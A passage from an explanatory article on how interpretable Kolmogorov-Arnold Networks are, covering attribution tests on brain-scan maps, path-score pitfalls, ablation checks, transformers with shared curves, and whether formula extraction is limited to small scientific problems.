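- *Deletion* removes the highest-ranked parts of a scan first and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls.
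- *Insertion* starts with an empty image and measures how quickly confidence rises as those parts return.
- *Sufficiency* measures whether the highest-ranked parts are enough for the network to make its prediction.

The maps highlighted parts of the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, the caudate nuclei, the medial prefrontal cortex and areas of the temporal lobe. Murthy and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier research on Alzheimer's disease. The agreement is encouraging, but it is not a very demanding test because the disease affects many regions. Repeating the analysis with shuffled diagnoses would show how often such regions appear by chance.

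Path scores based on absolute values can also be wrong. Suppose one hidden node computes x + y, another computes x − y, and the output adds them to give 2x. The output does not depend on y, but the two paths from y have the same absolute scores as the two from x, so the method would rank both inputs equally.

Changing the network directly can reveal such mistakes. Mysore (2026) does this in *Temporal Functional Circuits* for a KAN that forecasts time series by adding a correction to a linear forecast. The method links each edge to earlier points in the series, ranks the edges by the range of their outputs, and tests the ranking by setting edges to zero or removing their splines. In the example with x and y, setting both edges from y to zero would leave the output unchanged and show that y is irrelevant. Setting only one to zero would change the output to 2x − y or 2x + y, so the test has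 to remove both edges together.

### Image and language models

A natural measure of progress towards formulas in larger models would be the share of edges that match a named function. Bagrow and Bongard found that this share ranged from 19% to 78%, even on tabular data with training that favoured named functions.

This measure would be misleading for the transformer with shared curves. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, 73,728 edges share each of the eight curves. If one curve were a parabola, an eighth of the layer's edges would match a named function, but their weights would be no easier to interpret. The inputs to these curves are also learned features with no known meaning, as in the thermoelectric study.

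A more promising approach is to use a small KAN to study a large network of another kind. A project listed on Samy Mammeri's page at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, does this for parts of deep networks such as attention heads. The researchers disturb the parts, record how the output changes, fit a KAN to the results, and then approximate it with a symbolic formula. Earlier methods usually assume that the parts' effects add up, while a KAN can also represent interactions between them. The resulting formula describes how the output depends on the network's parts, not how the network turns an image or a sentence into an answer.

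### Are small problems enough?

A fair criticism of formula extraction is that it works only on small problems. Liu and colleagues largely accept this limit. They suggest KANs for users who care about accuracy or interpretability and can tolerate slow training, "at least for small-scale AI + Science problems".

Many scientific problems are small. Most equations in the Feynman dataset have only a few variables, and the new model of dye in arteries depends on three quantities. A law with three variables can be as valuable as one with three hundred. Training for ten minutes instead of one is a minor inconvenience if it produces a new law.

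But these problems are small partly because experts had already identified the relevant variables. Fluid dynamicists knew which quantities could affect the spread of dye, and mathematicians had spent decades defining the invariants that Liu and colleagues used for knots. A researcher who starts with raw images or thousands of gene measurements first has to find the right quantities, and pruning helps only if they are already among the inputs. Symbolic regression programs and small MLPs also work best on small problems, so they are strong alternatives to KANs there. The reply therefore justifies trying KANs on problems with a few well-chosen variables, but it does not support the broader claim that KANs are an interpretable replacement for MLPs, whose most important uses include large image and language models.
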